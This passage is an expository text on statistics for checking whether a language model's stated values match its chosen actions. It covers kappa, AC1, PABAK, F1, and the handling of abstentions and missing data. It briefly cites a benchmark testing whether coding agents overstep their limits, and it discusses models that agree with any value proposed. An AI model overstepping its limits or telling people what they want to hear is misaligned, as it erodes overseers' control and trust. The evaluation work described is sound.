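To estimate reliability, a researcher can split the questions at random into two halves, score the values on each half, and correlate the two sets of scores. Because each half is shorter than the full test, the Spearman–Brown formula adjusts the result upward. A correlation of r between halves implies a reliability of 2r/(1 + r) for the full test, so a correlation of 0.60 gives a reliability of 0.75. Repeating identical prompts is not a substitute for splitting the questions, because a deterministic model will give the same answers each time and the calculation will not capture the error that comes from the choice of questions.

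The attenuation formula is exact for Pearson correlations but only approximate for rank correlations. Dividing by an uncertain ceiling can also produce impossible correlations. For example, an observed correlation of 0.50 with estimated reliabilities of 0.40 and 0.50 becomes 1.12. The errors also may not be independent. If a model tends to pick whichever option comes first, and the same values come first in both formats, the shared bias will raise the observed correlation and the correction will raise it further.

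## The mathematics of agreement coefficients when most answers are the same

An agreement coefficient compares two sets of labels item by item, so it needs no ranking. Most coefficients subtract *chance agreement*, the matches that two unrelated sets of answers would produce. Statisticians define chance in different ways, and the choice of definition matters most when a model gives nearly the same answer every time.

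Suppose a researcher pairs 100 abstract questions about a value with 100 dilemmas. The researcher records "yes" when the model sides with the value and "no" when it sides against it. Here are two possible results:

| Table | Yes in both | Yes in question, no in dilemma | No in question, yes in dilemma | No in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 45 | 5 | 5 | 45 |
| Lopsided | 90 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

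The model's answers match on 90 of 100 items in each table. Cohen's κ is 0.80 for the balanced table and −0.05 for the lopsided one. Gwet's AC1, another agreement coefficient, is 0.80 for the balanced table and 0.89 for the lopsided one.

### One formula and several definitions of chance

The chance-corrected coefficients in this section share one form:

coefficient = (A_o − A_e) / (1 − A_e)

A_o is the observed agreement, and A_e is the agreement expected by chance. The numerator is the surplus over chance, and the denominator is the largest surplus possible. A coefficient of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Since A_o is 0.90 in both tables, any difference between coefficients comes from A_e.

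*Cohen's κ* calculates A_e from each list's own share of "yes" answers, as if the two lists were independent. If the shares are p and q, then A_e = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). In the balanced table both shares are 0.50, so A_e is 0.50. In the lopsided table both are 0.95, so A_e is 0.9025 + 0.0025, or 0.905. The observed agreement of 0.90 is slightly lower, so κ is −0.005/0.095, or about −0.05.

*Scott's π* pools the two lists into one share, p̄, and sets A_e = p̄² + (1 − p̄)². It equals κ when both lists contain the same number of "yes" answers. Otherwise κ is higher. Suppose a model sides with a value in 90 of 100 abstract questions but only 50 dilemmas, and all 50 are among the 90. Its answers match on 60 items. κ is 0.20 and π is 0.05, because κ calculates chance agreement from each list's own share of "yes" answers instead of the pooled share. Cohen also proposed dividing κ by the highest value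 that the two totals permit. That maximum is 0.20 here, so the corrected κ would be 1 even though the model failed to act on 40 of its 90 statements.

*Krippendorff's α* also pools the lists, but imagines drawing two of the 200 answers without putting the first one back. If m of the M answers are "yes",

A_e = [m(m − 1) + (M − m)(M − m − 1)] / [M(M − 1)]

For the lopsided table, the expected agreement under α is 0.9045, so α is −0.047, compared with −0.053 for π. The two coefficients converge as the number of answers grows. Researchers often choose α because it can handle missing entries.

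The *uniform-chance coefficient* treats every answer as equally likely, so A_e is 1/k for k options. Its names include Bennett's S, Holley and Guilford's G, the Brennan–Prediger coefficient and PABAK, for "prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa". Tian, Chinchilli and colleagues (2024) explain the last name in *Interrater agreement statistics under the two-rater dichotomous-response case with correlated decisions*. PABAK is the κ obtained after replacing the two cells where the answers match with their average, and the two where they differ with theirs. This turns the lopsided table into the balanced one, so PABAK is 0.80 for both. With two options, it equals twice the observed agreement minus 1, which critics say corrects for nothing.

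*AC1*, which the statistician Kilem Gwet proposed, starts from an account of how raters behave. Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet’s AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen’s kappa*, set out the derivation:

1. On some items a rater is certain of the answer. On the others the rater flips a fair coin.
2. Chance agreement occurs when at least one rater guesses and the answers match. Its probability is half the probability that at least one rater guesses.
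3. Nobody can observe that probability, so Gwet approximates it by 4p̄(1 − p̄). This is 1 when half the answers are "yes" and approaches 0 as one answer takes over.
4. Hence A_e = 2p̄(1 − p̄).

For the lopsided table, A_e is 0.095 and AC1 is 0.805/0.905, or 0.89. Vach and Gerke point out that 2p̄(1 − p̄) is the rate at which two independent raters with the same share of "yes" answers would *disagree*. So if agreement stays at 90 percent while the answers become more lopsided, κ falls and AC1 rises.

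Step 3 is the weak point for language models. It implies that they guess on every item in the balanced table but on only 19 percent of items in the lopsided one. It therefore treats a model that weighs each case and sides with the value half the time as guessing, and a model that says "yes" out of habit as certain.

| Coefficient | Expected agreement, two options | Balanced | Lopsided |
|---|---|---|---|
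| κ | pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) | 0.80 | −0.05 |
| π | p̄² + (1 − p̄)² | 0.80 | −0.05 |
| α | As π, without replacement | 0.80 | −0.05 |
| PABAK | 1/2 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| AC1 | 2p̄(1 − p̄) | 0.80 | 0.89 |

Some of these coefficients also change when a researcher adds options that the model never uses. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* gives AC1's expected term for k options as the sum of p(1 − p) over the options, divided by k − 1. Suppose the balanced table came from an expanded-choice format that also offered "equal" and "it depends", and the model never chose either. PABAK would rise from 0.80 to 0.87 and AC1 from 0.80 to 0.88, while κ, π and α would stay the same.

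*Multi-Label Agreement* (Menzner and Leidner, 2026) shows a similar effect with real annotations. Three people labeled four news sentences using a list of 31 types of bias, 20 of which nobody chose. Dropping those 20 lowered the average-based versions of AC1 from 0.90 to 0.65 and of PABAK from 0.83 to 0.52, but left the π-type coefficient at 0.23.

### Partial credit for ordered answers

If the possible answers are "privacy", "equal" and "care", moving from "privacy" to "equal" is a smaller change than moving from "privacy" to "care". Unweighted κ counts both as plain disagreements. Cohen (1968), in *Weighted kappa*, introduced a version that gives each kind of disagreement its own weight:

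weighted κ = 1 − (weighted observed disagreement / weighted expected disagreement)

Linear weights count the steps between two answers, and quadratic weights square that count. Suppose two lists of a model's answers match on 92 of 100 items, and each list contains 38 "privacy", 24 "equal" and 38 "care".

| Eight mismatches | Unweighted κ | Linear | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| All one step apart | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
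| All two steps apart | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.79 |

The weights make sense only if the answers form a scale. "Equal" can fall between the two values, but "it depends" can't, because it may stand for a conditional rule. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, argue that weighted, α-like coefficients suit many annotation tasks, but concede that weights make the coefficients harder to interpret.

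Weighting doesn't solve the problem of a dominant answer. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of legal reasoning extracted by AI, reports weighted κ values for rating scales on which most ratings were the same, and warns that κ can vary widely or turn negative in such data. For a count with well-spread values, it reports a linear κ of 0.91 and a quadratic κ of 0.85. It prefers AC2, the weighted form of AC1, for the lopsided scales. An appendix to *LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), on recommending legal documents, makes the same choice because the denominators of κ and α shrink toward zero when one category dominates.

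### F1 and the choice of the positive answer

F1 comes from classification, where it combines precision (how many of the cases flagged as positive really are) with recall (how many of the positive cases were found). Evaluations of models' values also use it, among them ValueActionLens, which compares stated values with chosen actions. For two lists of answers,

F1 = 2 × (positive in both) / [2 × (positive in both) + mismatches]

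The F1 formula leaves out items that are negative in both lists. In the lopsided table, F1 is 180/190, or 0.95, if "yes" is the positive answer, and 0/10, or 0, if "no" is. Averaging the two gives 0.47, and weighting them by how often each answer occurs gives 0.90. If a paper reports only "F1", the score could be any of these four numbers. In the balanced table all four are 0.90. Statisticians call the two class-specific scores positive and negative agreement, and Tian and colleagues note that Cicchetti and Feinstein recommended reporting both alongside κ.

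Swapping the two lists leaves F1 unchanged, which suits a comparison where neither list is the truth. But it also means F1 adds together two different failures: stating a value without acting on it, and acting on a value without having stated it. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026) gives a practical example of how two models that select studies for a review can have similar F1 scores even though one wrongly discards far more relevant studies.

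F1 doesn't correct for chance either. If a model answers "yes" at random 95 percent of the time in both formats, its expected F1 is about 0.95, the same as for the lopsided table.

### Evidence from simulations and real raters

Silveira and Siqueira (2022), in *Better to be in agreement than in bad company*, computed a range of coefficients for all 1,028,789 possible two-by-two tables with 1 to 68 items. The median rank correlation with their benchmark, G (another name for PABAK), was 0.99 for AC1, 0.96 for π, 0.87 for κ and 0.76 for F1. They recommend G and AC1. One of their test cases is the lopsided table with every count doubled, which they class as high agreement, so they count its κ of −0.05 as a failure.

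This result depends largely on the choice of benchmark. With two options, G is raw agreement on a different scale, so the correlations measure how closely each coefficient follows raw agreement, even though chance correction is supposed to depart from it. The study also counts every possible table once, however rarely it would occur in practice.

*A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability* (Wongpakaran et al., 2013) used clinical data. Pairs of raters, mostly psychiatrists, assessed 67 patients for 12 personality disorders, and the paper analyzed the four pairs that had seen the most patients. Agreement ranged from 84 to 100 percent. κ ranged from 0 to 1, with a mean of 0.82, and AC1 ranged from 0.75 to 1, with a mean of 0.95. For antisocial personality disorder, one pair agreed on 17 of 19 patients, and in 16 of those cases both raters judged the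 disorder absent. κ was 0.44 and AC1 was 0.87.

The researchers, who included Gwet, concluded that AC1 was better because it stayed close to percent agreement and varied less with prevalence. But nobody knew the correct diagnoses, so the study can't show which coefficient was more accurate. The mean κ of 0.82 also depends on counting κ as 1 in 10 of the 48 tables, where both raters said "no" for every patient and κ is undefined (0/0). Leaving those tables out lowers the mean to 0.77, and counting them as 0 lowers it to 0.61.

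A controlled experiment offers better evidence. In *Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities* (Zhao, Feng and colleagues, 2022), more than 300 people judged online which of several bars was longest. The researchers knew the right answers and assembled the judgments into 384 sessions, each with 100 items rated by two people. They attributed matching wrong answers to guessing and assumed that equally many matching guesses had been right. They therefore subtracted twice the number of wrong matches from the observed agreement and called the remainder true reliability.

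Raw agreement explained 84 percent of the variation in true reliability, AC1 72 percent, and κ, π and α 31 percent each. When the same option was correct in 99 percent of cases, or in only 1 percent, true reliability averaged 0.56, AC1 0.62 and κ 0.04. κ can clearly be far too low for people who examine each item. But the benchmark doesn't distinguish skill from habit. Two people who always picked the option that was correct 99 percent of the time would agree on all 100 items and both be wrong on one, for a "true reliability" of 0.98.

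Menzner and Leidner simulated annotators who ignored the items and answered at random. When each said "yes" 80 percent of the time, the π-type coefficient averaged about 0, PABAK 0.36 and AC1 0.53. The results at 20 percent were almost the same. A score of zero means "no more agreement than independent answers would produce" only for the π-type coefficient.

Tian and colleagues review earlier simulations that reached conflicting conclusions. Gwet's simulations favored AC1. Grant, Button and Snook judged coefficients by how well they tracked raters' ability to tell positive cases from negative ones, and favored κ and the phi coefficient. Xu and Lorber used three criteria of their own and ranked G first and AC1 second. Vach and Gerke find Gwet's result unsurprising because he had defined the "true" agreement using the framework that produced AC1.

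### Whether a low κ is a mistake

High agreement with a low κ is known as the *prevalence paradox*, and recent AI evaluations often treat it as a defect of κ. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* uses AC1 on the grounds that κ "overestimates chance agreement". *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) reports raw agreement, PABAK and AC1 instead of κ for deliberately lopsided validation sets. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), κ is 0.000 wherever one annotator gave the dominant answer every time, and the paper relies on AC1 and raw agreement to argue that its annotators were reliable.

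*Measuring Agreement Among Several Raters Classifying Subjects Into One-or-More (Hierarchical) Nominal Categories* (Moons and Vandervieren, 2023) reports Gwet's objection that κ calculates expected agreement from all the answers, as if raters had given every one at random. But a rater may say "yes" 95 times because "yes" is correct for 95 items. Kraemer and colleagues reply that high reliability is hard to achieve by any measure when the items hardly differ.

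Artstein gives an example that favors κ. Two annotators search 19,000 words for the rare passages in which a gene is renamed, and each marks 200 words. If they mark none of the same words, they still agree on about 98 percent of the text. κ is −0.01, while AC1 is 0.98. In Vach and Gerke's less extreme example, two raters each say "yes" to 90 of 100 items and never agree on a "no". They match on 80 items, the fewest those totals allow, but AC1 is still 0.76.

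When both lists contain the same number of "yes" answers, κ equals the rate at which the model acts on the value after endorsing it minus the rate after declining to endorse it. In the balanced table these rates are 90 and 10 percent, so κ is 0.80. In the lopsided table they are 94.7 and 100 percent, so κ is −0.053. The 100 percent rate comes from only five items, so the low κ is better evidence of a poor test than of an inconsistent model.

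κ is also sensitive to small changes in the data. If two of the ten mismatches became shared "no" answers, κ would rise from −0.05 to 0.29, while AC1 would rise only from 0.89 to 0.91. A large-sample formula in Tian and colleagues' review gives the original κ a 95 percent interval of about −0.09 to −0.02, which is narrow only because no item has "no" in both lists. After the change, the interval is −0.07 to 0.65.

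Even with plenty of data, κ depends on how common each answer is as well as on how well the judge tells them apart. Suppose an AI judge catches 90 percent of violations and clears 90 percent of harmless cases. κ is 0.80 if half the cases are violations, 0.43 if 5 percent are, and 0.14 if 1 percent are, although the judge is equally good each time. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) therefore recommends averaging the two success rates when choosing judges, which gives 0.90 in all three cases. This works when the correct labels are known, but in a consistency evaluation neither the statements nor the choices are the correct labels.

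Researchers can also be too quick to dismiss a low κ as an effect of prevalence. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) tests whether coding agents overstep their limits. One AI judge, Gemini-3-Flash, had a κ with human annotators of 0.85 on file reading, but −0.01 and −0.02 on two rare kinds of violation. The paper attributes the negative values to the prevalence paradox, since a few disagreements on rare cases are enough to push κ below zero. But the judge is supposed to find those rare violations, and a high AC1 would not show that it does.

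Raw agreement can exceed κ even when answers are evenly split. With two evenly used answers and 85 percent agreement, κ is 0.70, and the 15-point gap comes entirely from rescaling. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports larger gaps, of 34 to 41 percentage points, for all 21 AI judges on the benchmark MT-Bench. The best judge had 84.9 percent agreement and a κ of 0.51, which implies an expected agreement of 0.69. The paper attributes the gap to balanced labels, but balance lowers expected agreement. With two options, an expected agreement of 0.69 would require about 81 percent of the answers to be the same.

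Researchers on both sides could agree that κ and AC1 need separate scales. Wongpakaran and colleagues applied labels commonly used for κ to both coefficients, and one pair's agreement on schizoid personality disorder was "moderate" under κ but "substantial" under AC1. Vach and Gerke object to this use of the labels, as does *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports α, κ and raw agreement together rather than relying on a single number.

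### A model that agrees with every value it is offered

Language models often answer yes to whatever value a researcher proposes. The table below shows four such models. The first two rows use counts from Silveira and Siqueira's test tables, and the last row shows the average result of random answers.

| Behavior | Agreement | κ | π | PABAK | AC1 | F1 for "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endorses all 200 values, acts on 190 | 95% | 0 | −0.03 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
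| Endorses all 200 values, acts on 10 | 5% | 0 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.90 | 0.10 |
| Says "yes" every time in both formats | 100% | 0/0 | 0/0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Says "yes" at random 95% of the time in both | 90.5% | 0 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

The first two rows show a serious problem with κ. If a model endorses every value, κ is 0 whether it acts on nearly all of them or almost none. κ measures only how well the model's statements predict which values it will act on, and statements that never vary can't predict this. Checking whether the model acts on the values it endorses requires a different statistic. AC1 distinguishes the two models, but so does raw agreement.

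The third row shows a problem with AC1, which gives a perfect score to a model that answers "yes" to everything, even if its answers don't depend on the question. Raw scores from AI judges have a similar problem. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) points out that a judge that marks every response correct produces a perfect score whatever the true accuracy. κ is undefined in the third row, which is less misleading than a perfect score, although *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) records such cases as 0 and Wongpakaran and colleagues recorded them as 1.

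In the fourth row, the model might be saying "yes" out of habit, or it might be firmly committed to the values and slip at random on 5 percent of the items in each format. Both would produce the same table on average, so no coefficient calculated from its four counts can distinguish them. AC1 is high because its derivation assumes that one-sided answers indicate certainty, but here they could also come from habit.

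The researcher can distinguish a committed model from one that accepts every proposal by changing the questions. Half of the abstract questions could propose putting the value second, and half of the dilemmas, chosen independently, could propose an action against it. The researcher would still code each answer by whether it favors the value. A model that accepts every proposal would then match itself on only half of the items, and κ, π, PABAK and AC1 would all be 0. A committed model would keep its 90.5 percent agreement. If the researcher instead reversed each abstract question together with its matching dilemma, the model that accepts every proposal would score 1 on all four coefficients.

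Even with independent reversals, κ would stay near 0 for the committed model, because its few "no" answers are random slips that don't recur across formats. To get an informative κ, the researcher would need to include conflicts in which the model has good reason to put the value second, such as whether to break a confidence to prevent a death.

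## Methods for missing answers and abstentions

Every coefficient so far compares two answers, so when a model abstains, the researcher has to either leave the item out or decide how to count the abstention. This decision can change the score more than the choice of coefficient does.

A researcher might pose 100 conflicts between a value and a user's instructions, each as both an abstract question and a dilemma. In either format, the model can side with the value, side against it, or abstain.

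| | Dilemma: for the value | Dilemma: against | Dilemma: abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question: for the value | 17 | 3 | 10 |
| Question: against | 3 | 17 | 0 |
| Question: abstains | 19 | 6 | 25 |

Both answers are decisive on 40 items, and 34 of these match. The model abstains in both formats on 25 items and in only one format on 35. The same table can produce all of these scores:

| Treatment of abstentions | Agreement | Cohen's κ |
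|---|---|---|
| Delete every item with an abstention | 34/40 = 85% | 0.70 |
| Place abstention midway between the two sides | 76.5% | 0.42 |
| Count every item with an abstention as half a match | 64% | 0.27 |
| Make abstention a third category | 59% | 0.38 |
| Give no credit for any item with an abstention | 34% | 0.21 |
| Let each abstention hide either choice | 34% to 94% | −0.32 to 0.88 |

### What each treatment assumes

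Deleting items with missing answers or abstentions means assuming that they would have matched as often as the rest. It also leaves less data, which widens the margin of error. At an 85 percent match rate, the usual 95 percent margin is about 11 percentage points either way with 40 items and 7 with 100.

In rankings, the usual alternative to deletion is to count a non-answer as half a win for each value, which means setting S to 0.5 in the Elo formula. Suppose truthfulness wins 4 comparisons, loses 1 and draws an abstention in 10, while privacy wins 10 and loses 5. Deletion gives truthfulness a win rate of 80 percent and ranks it above privacy, at 67 percent. With half-wins, truthfulness drops to 60 percent and privacy ranks higher. Half a win is a fair reading of "they matter equally" but not of a refusal. (Ranking models with explicit ties estimate a separate probability for a tie.)

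Midpoint coding places abstention halfway between "for" and "against", which is equivalent to using weighted κ with linear weights. A pair of answers gets half credit if one is an abstention and full credit if both are. Agreement is therefore 76.5 percent, compared with 64 percent when every pair containing an abstention gets half credit. With quadratic weights, a pair with one abstention gets three-quarters credit, and κ rises from 0.42 to 0.48. Both weightings suit abstentions that mean "equal" but not those that mean "it depends", and they make no sense for output that the software could not read.

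Filling gaps with central values also distorts scores. *Dealing with missing data in a multi-question depression scale* compares six ways to fill in unanswered items. Replacing a missing answer with the average for that question understated how much the scores varied, and agreement with the complete data, measured by κ, fell steadily as the share of missing answers rose from 10 to 30 percent. Filling in a value's missing ratings with the middle of the scale will similarly pull that value toward the middle of the ranking.

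Treating abstention as its own category assumes that it is an answer like any other and that two abstentions mean the same thing. If 10 of the 25 shared abstentions pair "they matter equally" with a refusal, those 10 aren't matches, and agreement falls from 59 to 49 percent. Using a separate category for each kind of abstention avoids this error, if the answer options or the coders distinguish them.

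Imputation replaces a missing answer with a prediction. Warrens, de Raadt and colleagues (2025), in *Weighted Kappa for Interobserver Agreement and Missing Data*, tested a version called predictive mean matching, which works like this:

1. Fit a regression that predicts the answers in one list from the other list and any other recorded variables.
2. Draw a new set of regression coefficients at random, to reflect the uncertainty in the fit, and predict every answer.
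3. For each gap, find items with observed answers and similar predictions, pick one at random, and copy its answer.
4. Repeat the process to get several completed datasets (they used five), compute κ in each, and average the results.

Filling in missing choices by regression keeps more of the natural spread than filling in averages does. But if the regression predicts those choices from the model's stated answers, it estimates the link between the two from the items the model answered. The completed data will then show roughly the same consistency as the 40 decisive items, but the result will appear to be based on 100.

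Bounds give the range of possible agreement without predicting the missing answers. Agreement is 34 percent if only the 34 observed matches count as agreement, and 94 percent if only the 6 observed mismatches count as disagreement. A researcher who accepts the shared abstentions as real matches can narrow the range to between 59 and 94 percent. Even the wider range assumes that each missing answer hides a choice. If the model has no order between the two values, the bounds describe what it might say if forced to choose.

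### Missing at random and missing not at random

Whether deletion is safe depends on why the answers are missing. Statisticians distinguish three mechanisms, which Warrens and colleagues describe for agreement studies. Answers are *missing completely at random* if the chance of a gap is unrelated to anything in the data. They are *missing at random* if the chance depends only on variables the researcher has observed, such as the topic of the question. In all other cases they are *missing not at random*, for instance when the chance of a gap depends on the missing answer itself.

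"Missing at random" is a confusing name, because the gaps can follow a strong pattern as long as the recorded data account for it. A second invented example has 50 medical conflicts and 50 workplace conflicts. If the model answered everything, its statements and choices would match on 30 of the medical conflicts and 45 of the workplace ones, or 75 percent overall. But it leaves 40 conflicts unanswered, for one of three reasons. The last column averages the two topics' agreement rates with equal weight.

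| When the model abstains | Medical: matches/answered | Workplace: matches/answered | After deletion | Topics reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally often on every conflict | 18/30 | 27/30 | 75% | 75% |
| More often on medical conflicts | 12/20 | 36/40 | 80% | 75% |
| On the hardest conflicts in each topic | 15/20 | 40/40 | 92% | 87.5% |

When abstentions depend only on the topic, deletion gives too much weight to workplace conflicts, and reweighting fixes the error. When the model abstains on the conflicts it finds hardest, the remaining conflicts in each topic are easier than average, so reweighting removes only part of the error. In this example, the model's two answers would have matched on only half of the 40 hardest conflicts, and none of those mismatches appear in the data. The researcher can't detect the problem by counting abstentions, because both patterns produce 30 among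 the medical conflicts and 10 among the workplace ones.

The researcher could measure difficulty independently of the abstentions, by asking people to rate how hard each conflict is or by checking how often other models change their answers when the wording changes. If the model's abstentions depended only on that measure, the missing answers would be missing at random, and reweighting by difficulty would work. The researcher could also give the model a sample of the unanswered conflicts again as forced choices, although the order of the options may affect a forced answer more than the values do.

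### Agreement coefficients that use partial records

A *partial record* is an item with an answer in one format but not the other. Krippendorff's α allows for missing data, but *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) counts only "pairable" values, meaning those with at least one other value for the same item. With only two lists, α therefore ignores partial records. For the first set of 100 conflicts, α uses the 80 answers on the 40 fully decisive items and comes to 0.70, the same as κ after deletion.

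The allowance for missing data matters when each item has more than two answers. An item with m answers contains m(m − 1) ordered pairs, and α weights each pair by 1/(m − 1) so every answer counts once. An item missing one of four answers still contributes the other three. In Krippendorff's example, four observers rate 12 items, and 7 of the 48 possible ratings are missing. One item has a single rating, which drops out, and the other 40 ratings give an α of 0.743.

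Gwet (2015), in *On Krippendorff's Alpha Coefficient*, calculated four other chance-corrected coefficients for the same ratings, all between 0.76 and 0.78. With few missing ratings and no dominant category, the choice of coefficient made little difference.

A researcher could collect three paraphrases of each question and three versions of each dilemma, then compute α over all six answers. But this would mix two kinds of inconsistency, because α would fall both when a model contradicts itself between paraphrases and when its choices contradict its statements.

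Gwet's version of κ for missing data uses partial records only to estimate chance agreement, because a lone answer is evidence of how often the model favors the value but not of whether the missing answer would have matched. Observed agreement still comes from the 40 items with two decisive answers. Expected agreement is based on each list's shares among all of its decisive answers. The model sides with the value in 30 of its 50 decisive answers to questions and 39 of its 65 in dilemmas, or 60 percent in each. A_e is therefore 0.36 + 0.16, or 0.52, and κ is 0.33/0.48, or 0.69. Gwet's AC1 treats partial records in a similar way, which raises it from 0.70 after deletion to 0.73.

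de Raadt, Warrens and colleagues (2019), in *Kappa Coefficients for Missing Data*, tested three versions of κ by simulation. They started with complete tables of 100 items, erased between 5 and 30 percent of the ratings, and checked how closely each version recovered the original κ. When they erased ratings completely at random, deletion and Gwet's κ had almost no bias. Treating "missing" as a category did much worse. In a balanced table with a true κ of 0.80, it lowered κ by 0.24 on average when each rater lost 10 percent of the ratings, and by 0.51 when each lost 30 percent.

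They also tested ratings that were missing not at random, and deletion still did well, with an average error of at most 0.06 in the two-category tables. But they erased only ratings in one category, as if a model sometimes withheld the answer "privacy" but never the answer "care". They didn't erase the items on which the raters were most likely to disagree, so the result may not hold when a model abstains on the hardest conflicts.

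Warrens and colleagues later found small errors for weighted κ under the same kind of erasure, but they called that mechanism "rather mild" and expected all their methods to do worse under more demanding ones. When missingness depended on a recorded variable, predictive mean matching had the least bias of the three methods they compared.

The poor result for the category version also depends on what the researcher wants to estimate. De Raadt and colleagues compared each result with the κ of the ratings before erasure, which is the right target if a rater gave a judgment that was later lost. If a model's actual answer is "it depends", nothing is missing, and deleting that answer discards data.

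Anyone who computes Gwet's κ by hand should also check the formula for expected agreement. De Raadt and colleagues warn that the version in the 2012 and 2014 editions of Gwet's handbook biases the result upward, and they recommend the corrected version on the book's errata page.

### Rankings with missing items

A value can also be missing from one of the rankings entirely, because the model refuses every question about it or the dilemmas never test it. Emond and Mason, whose τ-x codes each ranking as a table of 1s and −1s, suggested entering 0 wherever an item is unranked. Yoo and colleagues show that this isn't enough, because the zeros add nothing to the numerator but the denominator still counts every pair. If both rankings cover the same 10 of 16 values, τ-x can't exceed 90/240, or 0.375, even when the rankings are identical.

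Their solution is to divide by the pairs that both rankings cover. With n̄ as the number of items ranked in both lists,

scaled τ-x = (sum of the products of matching cells) / [n̄(n̄ − 1)]

Scaled τ-x equals ordinary τ-x after deleting every item that either list leaves unranked. The scaling is a clear improvement for combining several judges' rankings into one, which was the goal of Yoo and colleagues. In one of their examples, ten judges each rank two of five objects, and their answers together suggest the order 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. An eleventh judge ranks all five in reverse. Under unscaled τ-x, the two best compromise rankings had correlations of −0.2 and −0.6 with the order the ten judges suggested, because the eleventh judge ranked more objects and so had more influence.

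A consistency evaluation compares only two lists, and the scaled coefficient doesn't show how few items they share. If a model ranks only 2 of 16 values in both formats, and in the same order, it gets a perfect score based on 1 of the 120 pairs. With fewer than two shared items, the coefficient is undefined (0/0). The distance measure that Yoo and colleagues pair with it is set to 0 in that case, the same value it has for identical rankings.

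Yoo and colleagues allow incomplete rankings to reach 1 or −1 because, for their purpose, they want to use only the preferences that judges have expressed. They also discuss the opposing view that such rankings shouldn't be able to reach these values, since the missing preferences might raise or lower the similarity once known. Other measures make stronger assumptions. Distances for "top-k" lists assume that all the unranked items are tied below the ranked ones. Another distance they cite assigns 2 to a pair in opposite orders and 5/3 to a pair that one list orders and the other leaves out, so an omission adds five sixths as much distance as a contradiction.

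Zeng, Adams and Bodenham (2025), in *Exact Bounds of Spearman's footrule in the Presence of Missing Data*, take the possible values of the missing data into account. Spearman's footrule, D, is the sum of the absolute differences between each item's two ranks, so 0 means identical rankings. Say a model's stated order is A, B, C, D, E, and its choices put four of these values in the order C, A, D, E but never test B. Trying B in each position gives:

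| Revealed rank of B | Revealed order | D |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | B, C, A, D, E | 4 |
| 2 | C, B, A, D, E | 4 |
| 3 | C, A, B, D, E | 4 |
| 4 | C, A, D, B, E | 6 |
| 5 | C, A, D, E, B | 8 |

D therefore lies between 4 and 8. A common rescaling, 1 − 3D/(n² − 1), gives 1 for identical rankings and averages 0 for unrelated ones. The rescaled bounds are 0.50 and 0, so a single untested value makes it unclear whether the rankings are related.

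Checking every way of filling the gaps soon becomes impractical. For two lists of 100 items with 10 missing from each, Zeng and colleagues count about 4 × 10³⁹ combinations. When only one list has gaps, they find the lower bound by giving each missing item the rank it has in the complete list, starting with the item ranked first there and shifting the observed items to make room. They prove that no other way of filling the gaps gives a smaller D. For the upper bound, they use several constraints to narrow the set of values D could take. They extend both methods to gaps in either list or both.

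The bounds can also be used to test whether two lists are related. A result counts as significant only if it would be significant under every possible way of filling the gaps, so the test needs no assumption about why the data are missing. In the paper's simulations, the test had good power mainly when fewer than 15 percent of the pairs contained a gap. The method also assumes no ties, so it can't be used for many stated rankings.

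These bounds are wider than necessary when a model abstains on only some of a value's comparisons. In the earlier example, truthfulness won 4 comparisons and lost 1, and the model abstained on the other 10. Its win rate would be between 4/15 and 14/15 however the model answered those 10, but the footrule method would let a missing score take any value.

### Inconclusive ratings in the Italian research assessment

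Italy's research evaluation agency, ANVUR, scored some publications by peer review and others with a formula that combined citation counts and a measure of the journal. To show that the two methods were interchangeable, it applied both to random samples of journal articles in two experiments. When an article had many citations but appeared in a weak journal, or the reverse, the formula often returned "inconclusive", and ANVUR left the inconclusive articles out when it calculated weighted κ. Baccini, Barabesi and De Nicolao (2020), in *On the agreement between bibliometrics and peer review*, recalculated κ from the raw data in three ways.

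| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Articles sampled | 9,199 | 7,667 |
| Articles with both ratings | 7,597 | 6,041 |
| Weighted κ after deletion | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| Gwet's version | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| No credit for articles without both ratings | 0.23 | 0.21 |

By the guideline that Baccini and colleagues use, all six overall values count as "weak" agreement, so changing the treatment did not support ANVUR's claim. The treatment made more difference within fields. In the first experiment, κ for mathematics and computer science fell from 0.32 after deletion to 0.15 with no credit, and the number of fields with "poor" agreement rose from one to five out of ten. Economics and statistics stayed at 0.54 because that field's journal ranking never returned "inconclusive".

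The drop doesn't prove that ANVUR had removed the hardest articles, because giving no credit lowers κ even if the excluded articles are ordinary. The coefficient can no longer reach 1. In the 100 conflicts, the no-credit κ would be only 0.28 even if all 40 decisive pairs matched. The reviewers' ratings are better evidence, since two reviewers rated each article independently. In the first experiment, their κ was 0.28 on articles with a conclusive score and 0.19 on inconclusive ones, and the 95 percent intervals didn't overlap. The excluded articles were therefore harder to judge, and deleting them probably inflated the reported agreement. In the second experiment, the figures were 0.24 and 0.20, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

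The second experiment also lost 503 articles because reviewers declined or didn't respond, including 231 of 1,524 in medicine but only 9 of 662 in chemistry. Baccini and colleagues conclude that the data weren't missing at random, but the unequal rates show only that they weren't missing completely at random. If the gaps were random within each field, the data would still be missing at random in the statistical sense, because the researchers knew each article's field. To find out whether they were, the researchers would need to know why the reviewers declined.

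### Abstentions in the European Parliament and the United Nations

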